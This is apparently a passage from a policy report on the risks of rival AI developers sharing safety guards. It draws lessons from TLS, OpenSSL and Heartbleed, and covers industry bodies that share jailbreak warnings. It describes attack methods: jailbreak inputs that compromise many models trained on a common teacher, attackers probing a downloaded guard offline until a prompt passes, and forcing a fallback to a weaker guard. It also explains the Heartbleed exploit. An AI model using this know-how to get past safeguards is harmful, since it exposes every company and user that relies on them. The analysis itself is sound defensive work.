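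Finding the smallest set of inputs is a set-cover problem, which is impractical to solve exactly for large cases. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which looks for an input that compromises as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats on the rest. In the example, it would pick R first, then need both P and Q to reach A and F, for a total of three inputs instead of two. Their results are therefore upper estimates of the smallest number of inputs. For eight models, a search that always found the best next input would overestimate that number by a factor of at most 1 + ln 8, or about 3.1. This limit doesn't apply to a real search, which can miss the best input.

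The first test of the measure used 20 small image classifiers that read handwritten digits. After all 20 had trained on labels from the same teacher model, it took substantially fewer inputs to compromise 85% of them. Each classifier by itself was about as robust as before, so testing them individually would have missed the change.

They then trained two pools of language models on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and afterwards on reasoning from Anthropic's Claude Opus. The larger pool had eight models from five developers, and the smaller one had five Qwen models and one Llama model. The table shows the average number of inputs needed across 100 harmful requests from HarmBench.

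| Pool | Stage | To compromise all | To compromise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | Original | 5.408 | 2.0 |
| Eight models | After DeepSeek-R1 | 4.072 | 1.5 |
| Eight models | After Claude Opus | 3.824 | 1.4 |
| Six models | Original | 3.258 | 1.2 |
| Six models | After DeepSeek-R1 | 3.072 | 1.2 |
| Six models | After Claude Opus | 1.728 | 1.0 |

The number fell at every stage for the whole pool, but not evenly. Most of the effect came from DeepSeek-R1's outputs for the eight models and from Claude's for the six. The six started as base models without safety training, which may be one reason they needed fewer inputs from the beginning.

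Some of the decline may have a simpler cause than shared weaknesses. If further training makes each model easier to compromise, one input will tend to work on more of them. This is a real possibility here because Qwen3-8B became less safe when another research group trained it on SafeChain, whose answers come from DeepSeek-R1. In a third pool of ten small models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. This suggests that individual weakness is not the whole explanation, but the two scales are too different to tell how much of the decline it explains. A pool in which every model learned from a different teacher would be a useful comparison.

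The models in this study shared a teacher, not a safety component, so the results apply only indirectly to shared safety components. They apply fairly directly to refusal training data, because several developers that trained on SafeChain's answers would be training their models in much the same way as the models in these pools were trained. They apply less directly to a guard, which doesn't change the models' weights. A prompt that gets past a shared guard still has to get a harmful answer from each model behind it, and those models may differ as much as they would without the guard.

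### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested a more general idea, which they call the component-sharing hypothesis. It predicts that systems with components in common will more often fail the same people. They measure this by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected from independent failures:

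*H* = P(all fail) / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the systems' individual failure rates. Independent systems have an *H* of 1. Five copies of a guard that misses 10% of attacks have an *H* of 10,000.

One set of experiments used models trained to make several predictions about people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models either all trained on the same people's records or each trained on a separate random sample. Their individual accuracy was almost the same either way, but models that shared records were generally wrong about the same people more often. The effect was irregular and faded as the datasets grew.

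Sharing a large pretrained model had less predictable effects. On photographs of celebrities, classifiers trained from scratch had more failures in common than classifiers built on CLIP, a shared image model, although Bommasani and colleagues had expected the CLIP classifiers to have the most. They suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch learned quirks of the one small dataset they all used, while CLIP's much broader training prevented this. Results on text were closer to their expectations, though a method that left 99.92% of the shared model's parameters unchanged produced about the same degree of common failure as one that changed all of them.

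Two guards built on the same Llama model will not necessarily miss the same attacks, and guards built on different models may still do so, for example because their training data overlaps. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have different base models but drew some of their training prompts from the same Anthropic dataset.

Developers could share the data and each train their own guard. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out when this helps. Some errors come from chance in training, such as the random numbers a run starts with, and separate runs on the same data can avoid sharing these errors. Other errors come from gaps in the data, which extra runs cannot fix.

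Suppose one attack in 1,000 is of a type that a guard can learn to detect only from examples. A random sample of *n* attacks contains none of that type with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 attacks and 0.7% for 5,000. If the shared sample has none, all five developers will probably miss that type, however many guards they train. Attackers make the problem worse because they don't choose attacks at random and can search for types missing from the data.

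### A more accurate algorithm can lead to worse decisions

A common algorithm can do harm even without an attacker or an unusual event. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this for a simple model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two firms rank the same candidates, then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own ranking or a common algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's ranking. If both use the algorithm, they get the same list.

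A small example shows how both firms can lose. There are three candidates, and each firm cares only about hiring the best one. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm's figures are 52%, 30% and 18%. The other two candidates are equally likely to appear in either order. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring the best candidate, averaged over which firm goes first.

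| Choice | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own rankings | 41.25% | 41.25% |
| Only Firm 1 uses the algorithm | 42.75% | 40.6% |
| Both use the algorithm | 41.0% | 41.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than before. The loss comes from the second hire. If the first firm hires the top candidate on the shared list and that choice is wrong, the second firm must choose from the rest of the same faulty list. Its own ranking would have given it an independent chance of choosing correctly.

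Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm exists that both firms would adopt to their joint disadvantage. The result depends on two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. A much more accurate algorithm does not leave the firms worse off, because its second choice is also very good.

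This mechanism doesn't apply directly to guards, because one developer can block an attack without making it harder for another to do the same. A more accurate shared guard therefore always reduces the expected number of failures. A related problem can arise if five simultaneous failures do more than five times the harm of one. Each developer would gain by replacing a guard that misses 10% of attacks with a shared one that misses 8%. But if all five old guards shared half of their misses, the chance of all five failing together would rise from 5% to 8%. No single developer has much reason to consider the added risk to the others.

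### Which replies to the critics still hold with an attacker

Raghavan has since taken a more favourable view of shared algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the usual objections are weaker than people suppose. The paper is mainly about hiring and leaves several other fields to future work. Some of its replies depend on features of hiring that AI security doesn't have.

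A common objection to firms sharing a hiring algorithm is that it could shut the same people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 90 firms each hire a different person from 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. This reply doesn't apply to attacks, because the number of successful attacks isn't fixed. Their example of film awards is closer. Every jury can give its prize to the same actor, and they accept that a common ranking would then probably leave more people out. They expect competition to limit this, since viewers would lose interest in identical award shows. Competition is less likely to help with guards, because customers can't easily see which attacks a guard misses and so have little reason to reward a developer whose guard misses different ones.

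The exclusion objection is stronger for harmless users. If a shared guard wrongly blocks a toxicologist's question, asking another company's chatbot will not help. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations suggest that using different models can greatly reduce exclusion, even when their judgements are far from independent. Every firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interviews, however many firms there were. With 20 different models, about 20% got none, compared with the 0.3% expected if the models' rankings had been completely unrelated.

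A second objection is that a single algorithm gives all applicants the same target for gaming, which means raising their score without becoming better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants facing many algorithms can still pick one firm and game its system. This reply also applies to an attacker who needs only one success and can choose the weakest of five guards. It doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to compromise many systems, because work on a shared guard helps the attacker at every company that uses it. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest designing the algorithm to reward genuine improvement more than gaming, but a guard can't do the same because an attacker has no honest alternative to reward.

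Hedden and Raghavan also argue that market forces give firms a reason not to depend too much on a common algorithm, because a firm that looks for new information can hire good people whom the algorithm overlooked. But when a developer uses a different guard from its rivals, the benefit goes mostly to others. If its guard misses 10% of attacks, its own risk is much the same whether or not its rivals' guards miss the same ones.

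They find it most compelling to object that a common algorithm learns less, because separate algorithms try different options and together are more likely to discover the best one. Something similar could happen with guards. If one guard flags a new kind of attack that four others missed, its developer can warn the rest. If all five developers used the same guard and it missed the attack, there would be no disagreement to prompt an investigation.

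Hedden and Raghavan's best argument for shared guards is that a common algorithm can combine several separate ones. In their hiring simulations, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's estimates did better than separate rankings, which did better than an ordinary shared ranking. Five developers could pool their guards in a similar way and block any prompt that at least one guard flags. If each guard misses 10% of attacks, and half of those misses are common to all five, every developer would then miss 5% instead of 10%. The chance that all five fail would stay the same. But if each guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the combination could flag up to 5%. It would also cost about five times as much to run, and rivals would have to give each other access to their guards. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining algorithms is always practical.

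They also point out that problems are easier to find and correct in a single algorithm. This is also true of a shared guard if every company installs the correction quickly. Until they do, the companies are all exposed to the same flaw, as many websites were to the Heartbleed bug in 2014.

### Varying a shared guard

Computer security experts had much the same debate about operating systems. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argued that one system secured by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert people. Two systems also provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato that South American farmers grow. A small AI developer faces a similar choice if its options are a well-tested shared guard and a weak one of its own.

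In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) analysed how attackers would react and concluded that it makes sense to use the same software everywhere but have automated tools vary the copies. Developers could try something similar by fine-tuning a shared guard on their own traffic, or by giving different rules to a guard that reads a policy. Both changes take few resources, but the copies may still miss the same attacks.

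Shared weaknesses are hard to test for properly. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish between two safeguards that fail on the same prompt and two that fail on the same harmful request when the attacker writes a different prompt for each. Varied copies of a guard might do well on the first test and badly on the second. They would then stop an attacker who reuses one prompt everywhere, but not one who adapts it.

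A guard's miss rate also depends on the kind of attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the same guard classifier missed 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another. A shared guard that performs better than a developer's own against familiar attacks could be worse against new ones, and every company using it would be exposed at the same time.

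## SSL, TLS and OpenSSL: how web security became shared infrastructure

Competitors have for decades shared an important safety component, Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the connection between a web browser and a website. TLS became an open standard in 1999. Companies that use it don't have to design their own encryption, but a bug in OpenSSL, a popular TLS library, exposed a large part of the web in 2014.

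Companies that use TLS may share a specification, code and mathematics. The specification describes the messages that two computers exchange. The code implements the specification, and several organisations have written their own versions. The mathematics consists of problems that an attacker would have to solve to read the messages. Two companies can follow the same specification with different code, so a bug in one company's code need not affect the other, but a flaw in the mathematics affects every program that relies on it.

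### Netscape, Microsoft and the IETF

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, developed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) to protect traffic such as credit card payments. It never published version 1.0. According to the website of BearSSL, an independent TLS program, Netscape apparently showed it to outside researchers, who broke it immediately. Version 2.0, released in 1995, also had flaws. In *A history of Netscape/MSIE problems*, Hallam-Baker (1996) complained that Netscape had not considered integrity attacks, in which someone changes data instead of reading it. The programmer Simon Spero built a proxy server that could send users to the wrong site while the connection still appeared secure.

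Microsoft revised SSL 2.0 to make a rival protocol, PCT, which worked only in Microsoft's own browser and server software. Hallam-Baker thought Microsoft wanted to force Netscape to make SSL an open standard, because Netscape could otherwise change it at will and shut Microsoft out. But according to O'Reilly's *Appendix B. The SSL/TLS Protocol*, others in the industry complained that Microsoft wasn't interested in working with standards bodies. PCT did fix some of SSL 2.0's problems, as O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The SSL 3.0 Protocol* acknowledges.

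Netscape then completely rewrote its protocol as SSL 3.0. A lasting split would have been expensive for everyone else. If 70% of an online shop's customers used browsers with one protocol and 30% used browsers with the other, the shop would have had to support both or lose secure orders.

Representatives of Netscape and Microsoft met and agreed to hand SSL to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes technical standards for the internet. Barbara Fox, who represented Microsoft, compares such standards to treaties in *Internet TAO* (2002). Companies that adopt a standard implicitly agree to develop later versions through the same process. This protects users from sudden changes but stops a company from improving the protocol on its own. After Netscape gave up control of SSL, it had no economic reason, in Fox's view, to keep developing it.

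A joint effort by large companies does not always produce the winning standard. SSL displaced SET, another system for online payments, which Netscape, Microsoft, IBM, Visa and Mastercard had worked on together. Fox attributes this to SSL's simplicity, Netscape's market position, a specification that anyone could freely implement, and impatience to start doing business online.

The IETF's members are individuals, any of whom can submit a draft for comment. The TLS group argued over details on a public mailing list. In December 1996, one participant proposed the name "TLS 4.0" because a planned change would make the protocol incompatible with SSL 3.0. Allen (1996) replied that he didn't consider the change a major revision. The group was still publishing drafts in November 1998, when Allen and Dierks's *draft-ietf-tls-protocol-06* (1998) appeared.

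The finished standard, Dierks and Allen's *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0*, came out in January 1999 and differed little from SSL 3.0. The new name was chosen partly so that the IETF wouldn't seem to be rubber-stamping Netscape's work.

### What happens when a browser connects

Suppose a customer opens a bank's website. The browser and the bank's server software come from different companies, whose programmers have never seen each other's code. The two computers set up a secure connection in four steps:

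1. The browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports, and the server chooses from the list.
2. The server sends a certificate that links the bank's web address to a public key. An organisation called a certificate authority has signed the certificate. The browser checks the signature, if necessary through a chain of other certificates, against a key that came with the browser.
3. The computers establish a secret that an eavesdropper cannot work out, and derive encryption keys from it.
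4. Each computer sends a summary of the messages so far, protected with the new keys. If someone has altered the negotiation, the summaries don't match and the connection fails.

Step 3 depends on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, one of the methods TLS supports, both computers know two public numbers, such as 17 and 3. The browser secretly picks 6, divides 3⁶ by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. The server secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. The browser then raises 11 to the power 6, the server raises 15 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 8. They agree because

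(3⁷)⁶ = (3⁶)⁷ = 3⁴².

An eavesdropper sees 17, 3, 15 and 11, but not the secret 8. With numbers this small, anyone could find the browser's 6 by trying every power of 3. Real connections use numbers so large that trying every possibility would take impossibly long.

Every step fails unless both computers format and interpret the messages the same way. Dierks and Allen therefore rank interoperability second among their goals, after security. A browser maker with a better private protocol could use it only with servers that also supported it, so even rivals had a commercial reason to agree on a shared protocol.

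SSL also lets the server check a certificate from the user, but this optional feature needed much wider cooperation and did poorly. Fox reports that the cost of issuing certificates to everyone, and disputes over who should issue them, made it impractical. Websites used passwords instead, which she considers terrible security.

### Heartbleed and the missing length check

OpenSSL, a free program that implements the TLS protocol, started in 1998 and became part of much of the web's server software. Its serious flaws have mostly come from its code. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues list six flaws over 13 years that let attackers run their own code on a server and eight that leaked information. Only two arose from weaknesses in the protocol.

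In March 2012, OpenSSL released a version with a new feature called heartbeats, which lets one computer check that the other is still connected. One computer sends some data and states its length, and the other sends the same data back. But OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the actual length. An attacker could send the four letters "bird", state a length of 65,535, and receive the word followed by about 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory.

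That memory could contain passwords or the server's private key, which an attacker could use to impersonate the site. NIST's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, the official US record of the bug, lists all OpenSSL versions from 1.0.1 until the fix in 1.0.1g as vulnerable.

The repair was a simple comparison. A heartbeat message has 1 byte for its type, 2 bytes for the stated length, the data itself, and at least 16 bytes of padding. If the stated length is *n*, a message of *L* bytes is valid only if

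1 + 2 + *n* + 16 ≤ *L*.

For a "bird" message with a correctly stated length and the minimum padding, both sides equal 23. If the stated length is 65,535 instead, the left side is 65,554, and the corrected program discards the message.

### How far Heartbleed reached

OpenSSL announced the bug on 7 April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of HTTPS sites (those that support TLS) among the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. The range is wide because the researchers began scanning two days later, when many sites had already installed the fix. The upper figure comes from their finding that 60% of the sites supported heartbeats and 91% of those ran server software known to be vulnerable. For the lower figure, they used older data showing that 32.6% of sites supported two newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as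 heartbeats. Of those sites, 72.7% ran vulnerable software.

Netcraft, an internet research company, found heartbeats enabled on a smaller share of secure sites, 17.5%, which used about half a million certificates. Durumeric and colleagues also scanned servers beyond popular websites and estimated that 2 million were still vulnerable two days after the announcement. The bug also affected printers, security cameras and a checkout system for pizza shops.

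The bug did not affect TLS programs with different code. GnuTLS, NSS and at least four others either rejected the malformed message or did not support heartbeats, and Microsoft's web server was also unaffected. This is good evidence that independent implementations limit the damage from a bug, even when they all follow the same specification.

At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable, but within a day only five remained so. Attackers started scanning for vulnerable servers within 22 hours, and some operating system distributors had received no advance warning. Two months after the announcement, about 3% of HTTPS sites in the top million were still vulnerable.

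Installing the patch did not undo the harm if an attacker had already copied a site's private key. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, 73% patched OpenSSL within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced certificates, 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave them no protection against an attacker who had copied it.

Ordinary websites didn't need heartbeats, but OpenSSL turned them on by default. Site operators could not turn them off in a settings file and had to rebuild OpenSSL instead.

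### Paying for OpenSSL

The Heartbleed bug went unnoticed in OpenSSL's public code for two years, until Google and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently. The volunteer who wrote the faulty code had helped write the heartbeat specification, and another member of the project had approved the code. According to Schneier in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free, but none reviewed the code after its release. Some people had assumed that OpenSSL was safe because its code was public. In his blog for *April 2014* (2014), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejected the idea that open-source software is inherently more secure.

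Very few people had time to look at the code. All but one of OpenSSL's developers had other full-time jobs, and its foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Most of the foundation's revenue came from consulting, and its total revenue had never exceeded $1 million a year. Publicity about Heartbleed brought in about 200 donations in a week, totaling only about $9,000.

Larger companies then organised a common fund. In April 2014, The Linux Foundation announced that 12 companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, were backing it (*Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response*, 2014). eWeek reported that each was asked for $100,000 a year for three years and that the total soon passed $3 million. In May, The Linux Foundation (2014) announced that the fund would pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security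 audit. Five more companies had joined by then, including Huawei and HP.

These were small sums for companies of that size. The foundation's director told eWeek that every company he called wanted to help, which suggests a lack of organisation had been a bigger obstacle than unwillingness to pay. But he called just after a crisis, when companies had an unusually strong reason to agree.

Money also came from outside this group. Marquess (2014), in *Another record-breaking donation from Smartisan Technology*, reported two donations of 1 million yuan (about $160,000) each from one Chinese company. The first, along with smaller gifts, paid for another full-time developer.

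### Copies and independent programs

Some users preferred to maintain their own version of OpenSSL. Developers of the OpenBSD operating system copied the code to create LibreSSL and soon deleted 90,000 lines, according to Threatpost. They were already unhappy with how OpenSSL managed memory. Google had accumulated many changes to OpenSSL over the years and created its own version, BoringSSL. In the documentation, Google recommends that other companies not depend on BoringSSL, because Google changes it to suit its own needs.

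McConachie (2014), in *Heartbleed, LibreSSL, and the Importance of Implementation Diversity*, welcomed the variety. He cited a study of 2,120 vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems, which found that using different systems could substantially improve security. However, a copy such as LibreSSL starts with most of OpenSSL's code, including any undiscovered bugs. An independently written program such as GnuTLS offers better protection against those bugs but has its own, including three vulnerabilities that developers found in the first half of 2014.

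### Changing an algorithm without replacing TLS

Dierks and Allen wanted people to be able to add new encryption methods without designing a new protocol or writing an entire security library. TLS allows this through cipher suites, which are named combinations of algorithms. If a browser supports suites A and B, and a server supports B and C, they will use B. If researchers discover a weakness in B, the browser and server makers can add a new suite, D, and later remove B without changing the rest of the protocol.

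Companies keep a weak algorithm available for some time after they introduce its replacement, because a connection can use the new algorithm only if both the browser and the server support it. Suppose 70% of browsers and 60% of servers support the replacement, and that browser and server support are independent. Only 42% of connections could then use it, and the other 58% would fail if everyone removed the old algorithm immediately.

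An attacker can exploit this with a downgrade attack, which tricks two computers into using a weak algorithm although both support a better one. In an online discussion with the commenter ekr____, another user, matthewdgreen, describes Logjam, a downgrade attack from 2015, as an extension of one that people had noticed in 1996. Logjam relied on deliberately weak key exchange left over from old US export rules. The attacker could work out the secret while the connection was being set up and then forge the summaries in step 4, which should have revealed the interference.

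TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, has a better negotiation method and fewer algorithms to choose from. Its cipher suites don't work with earlier versions, and *TLS 1.3 -> TLS 2.0?*, a message to the working group, argued that the changes were large enough to justify a new major version number. But its designers made its messages look much like those of TLS 1.2, because faulty servers and network equipment had interfered with earlier upgrades. A common standard is hard to change once many companies' products depend on its details.

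Not every algorithm in TLS 1.0 was replaceable. The handshake always used the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, which turn data into short, unpredictable-looking strings. Dierks and Allen reduced the risk by using both. They split the secret into halves, *S*₁ and *S*₂, and generated key material with

PRF = P_MD5(*S*₁, label + seed) ⊕ P_SHA-1(*S*₂, label + seed).

Each *P* function stretches its half of the secret to the required length. The label identifies the purpose of the output, and the seed identifies the connection. The ⊕ operation compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If an attacker learned to predict the MD5 string, the result would still be unpredictable as long as the SHA-1 string remained so. Using MD5 for both halves would not have given this protection.

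### Weaknesses in the mathematics, December 2026

Better code cannot correct a weakness in the mathematics. In the Diffie–Hellman example, such a weakness might be a quick way to calculate the secret 6 from the public 15. An attacker who knew this method could calculate the shared secret.

AI has made such discoveries more likely. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a method for digital signatures. The other targeted a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

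A more serious announcement followed on 5 December. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and see no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so this section uses Diffie–Hellman only as an illustration.

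The remedy is to switch to post-quantum algorithms, which cryptographers had already designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised several, which depend on different mathematics and do not have the newly discovered weaknesses. Both AI companies had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027 and will switch critical systems sooner.

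Other competitors have backed the same standards. Three days before the disclosure, Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) appeared with the support of Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The eight companies urged organisations to follow US government guidance and switch as soon as possible.

Replacing a weak algorithm is far easier than designing a new protocol, but it doesn't solve everything. Changing algorithms now will not protect old traffic that attackers have already recorded if a weakness lets them recover its keys. The replacements could also have weaknesses. HAWK was itself designed for the post-quantum era. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI has become good at finding such weaknesses at an ideal time, while people are still choosing new algorithms. In the best case, he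 expects the algorithms that survive to deserve more confidence.

Public review is harder while the methods are secret. Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. He considers subtler results, such as the one on AES, harder to check even with a computer-verified proof, because an expert still has to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. Outsiders cannot make either kind of check on the December findings because the companies withheld the details to give defenders time to switch. That seems reasonable, but it leaves other companies to act on a warning they cannot examine.

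### Where AI safety components differ

Each part of TLS has a rough counterpart in AI safety, and the comparison shows how far a flaw might spread.

| Shared part of web security | Example of a flaw | Who is exposed | Repair | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Weak options that allow downgrade attacks | Users of any program that supports those options | Remove the options or revise the protocol | A written policy |
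| Code | Heartbleed | Users of certain OpenSSL versions | Install the correction and replace exposed keys | A guard classifier |
| Mathematics | The December 2026 findings | Users of the affected algorithms in any program | Change algorithms | Training data or a base model behind several guards |

The biggest difference is that rival AI developers don't need to agree. A browser is of little use if it cannot connect to other companies' servers, but OpenAI's guard works whether or not Anthropic uses the same one. AI developers therefore lack the pressure to be compatible that brought Netscape and Microsoft together, and would need another reason to agree, such as lower costs, better protection, or demands from customers and governments. Warnings about jailbreaks are closer to TLS, because companies can act on each other's warnings more easily if they describe and rate attacks in the same way.

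"Harmful" also has no agreed specification. To test for Heartbleed, Durumeric and colleagues sent a malformed heartbeat message that a correct program had to ignore. Any reply revealed the bug, whoever owned the server. A guard has no comparable test, because developers disagree about which answers are right. Meta's definition of unsafe text, for instance, differs from the one used in the BeaverTails dataset.

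TLS avoids some disagreements by leaving certain decisions out of the standard. Dierks and Allen let the designers of each application decide how to interpret certificates. OpenAI made a similar choice when it released gpt-oss-safeguard without a fixed policy. But while TLS programs follow exact rules about message format, gpt-oss-safeguard has to interpret a policy written in ordinary language, and it can misapply that policy even when everyone agrees on the wording.

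Repairs to guards are also less dependable than repairs to OpenSSL. The length check blocks every heartbeat message with an excessive stated length and accepts those with a correct one. When a developer retrains a guard on attacks it missed, the guard may still miss variants of them or start flagging harmless messages. Retraining can help, as it did for UniGuard on agent traces, but it left UniGuard far from fully repaired. Adopters would also have to check their alarm thresholds after each update.

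Openness is riskier for guards than for TLS. TLS depends on secret keys that are new for each connection, so publishing the protocol doesn't tell an attacker how to read anyone's messages. A guard has no such key, and anyone who downloads one can privately try thousands of prompts until one gets through, then use that prompt against every company that runs the same copy. Attackers can also probe a private guard, but only through the company's product, where the company may notice.

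### What AI developers could copy

Because of these differences, AI companies are unlikely to converge on one guard the way the web industry converged on TLS. They could still copy much of how that industry maintains its shared components.

Public scrutiny found flaws in SSL before the IETF standardised it, but OpenSSL's history shows that publishing code is not enough and that someone has to be responsible for checking it. For a shared guard, that would mean paying independent testers to write new attacks before each release, since guards often do much worse on unfamiliar prompts than on public ones.

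Maintenance also needs a regular budget. ROOST started with far more money than the Core Infrastructure Initiative raised at first, so the AI industry may have less trouble funding maintenance than OpenSSL did. But ROOST has many other projects, and a guard's upkeep depends largely on the company that made it. OpenAI could stop updating gpt-oss-safeguard, much as Netscape lost interest in SSL.

Adopters also need to hear about flaws. When Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of servers still vulnerable to Heartbleed, patching increased by 47%, even though the bug had been in the news for weeks. Most of the operators who answered a later survey already knew about the bug but had missed some of their machines or did not control them directly. The maker of an open guard usually knows how many people have downloaded it, but not which products contain it. A voluntary register of adopters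 would be cheap and would let the maker warn them privately before announcing a flaw.

Several guard models could implement one written policy, as several programs implement TLS. Anyone could then compare their verdicts on the same text and investigate the disagreements. The comparison would work best with guards trained on separate data. The policy would also need worked examples, since two guards can apply the same rule differently.

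Replaceable parts may be the easiest feature to copy. If guards accepted the same input format and returned the same kind of verdict, a company could exchange one for another without rebuilding the rest of its system. It could run the new guard alongside the old one and use its own traffic to set a threshold before switching. It would then need to remove the old guard everywhere. If the system still used the old guard for very long messages or when the new one was overloaded, attackers could create those conditions to reach the weaker guard, much as they once tricked browsers into using weak encryption.

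## Agreements between rival AI companies to share safety work

The leading AI developers have had to set up their own bodies for sharing safety work, whereas Netscape and Microsoft could take SSL to an existing standards body, the IETF. So far, the developers have used these bodies mostly to share warnings about attacks and dangerous capabilities, and much less to share finished components such as guards. Antitrust law makes some cooperation risky, especially when companies agree to limit what they build.

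### What members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that started in July 2023. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members must show that they can develop or deploy the most capable models at scale, which excludes most small developers. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not members.

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining its scope and legal protections. The Forum had also tried a simpler approach, helping to alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

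The agreement covers three kinds of information. The right-hand column adds what each could give away about the company that shares it.

| Kind of information | Examples | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data | Weaknesses in the company's own safeguards |
| Threats | Suspected attackers, signs of a cyberattack | That someone has attacked the company, and how |
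| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons, hacking, acting autonomously | How capable its unreleased models are |

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, new evaluations, and synthetic data for fine-tuning a model to fix a known safety gap. For example, if Anthropic reported a jailbreak, Google could try it on Gemini, generate variants of it, and train Gemini on its own refusals of them. Sharing prompts this way would be sensible, because ThinkSafe's results suggest that they are more useful to another developer than the accompanying answers.

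In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The Forum says that members' models and systems became safer as a result, but it gives no figures or specific cases, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies have exchanged.

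The full agreement isn't public either. A contributor to an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, could not work out how the Forum would enforce the agreement, if at all. Enforcement would be difficult in any case, because an engineer who learns how a rival's model failed cannot forget it when doing commercial work.

The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to distribute safety tools and resources that are too sensitive to publish. It would then be sharing components as well as warnings, but privately, unlike ROOST, which releases its work openly.

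### Detecting distillation together

In April 2026, news reports described a more commercial exchange, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect attempts to distil their models. A company that trains on a rival's outputs can get some of the rival's capabilities without paying for the research behind them, so all three have an interest in preventing distillation regardless of their views on safety.

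There is also a safety argument. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, told a US House subcommittee that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. He warned that if a developer then releases the student model openly, anyone can misuse it without safeguards to stop them. This limited claim seems right. A student may learn to answer difficult questions about hacking, but it doesn't acquire the classifiers that the original developer runs alongside the teacher model.

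Sharing information makes distillation easier to detect because each company sees only part of the traffic. A distiller that needs a million answers might spread its requests over 300 accounts, 100 at each of three companies. Each company may find nothing suspicious about its own 100 accounts. If the companies compare payment details or the wording of the requests, they may notice that one customer controls all the accounts.

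Each company gains directly by catching the distiller, so this kind of sharing is weak evidence that the same companies would share safety work that helped only the recipient. It may also carry more legal risk than exchanging jailbreaks. If three competitors share information about a customer and then all refuse to serve it, the customer could call that a group boycott. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

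### What companies give away and what they keep

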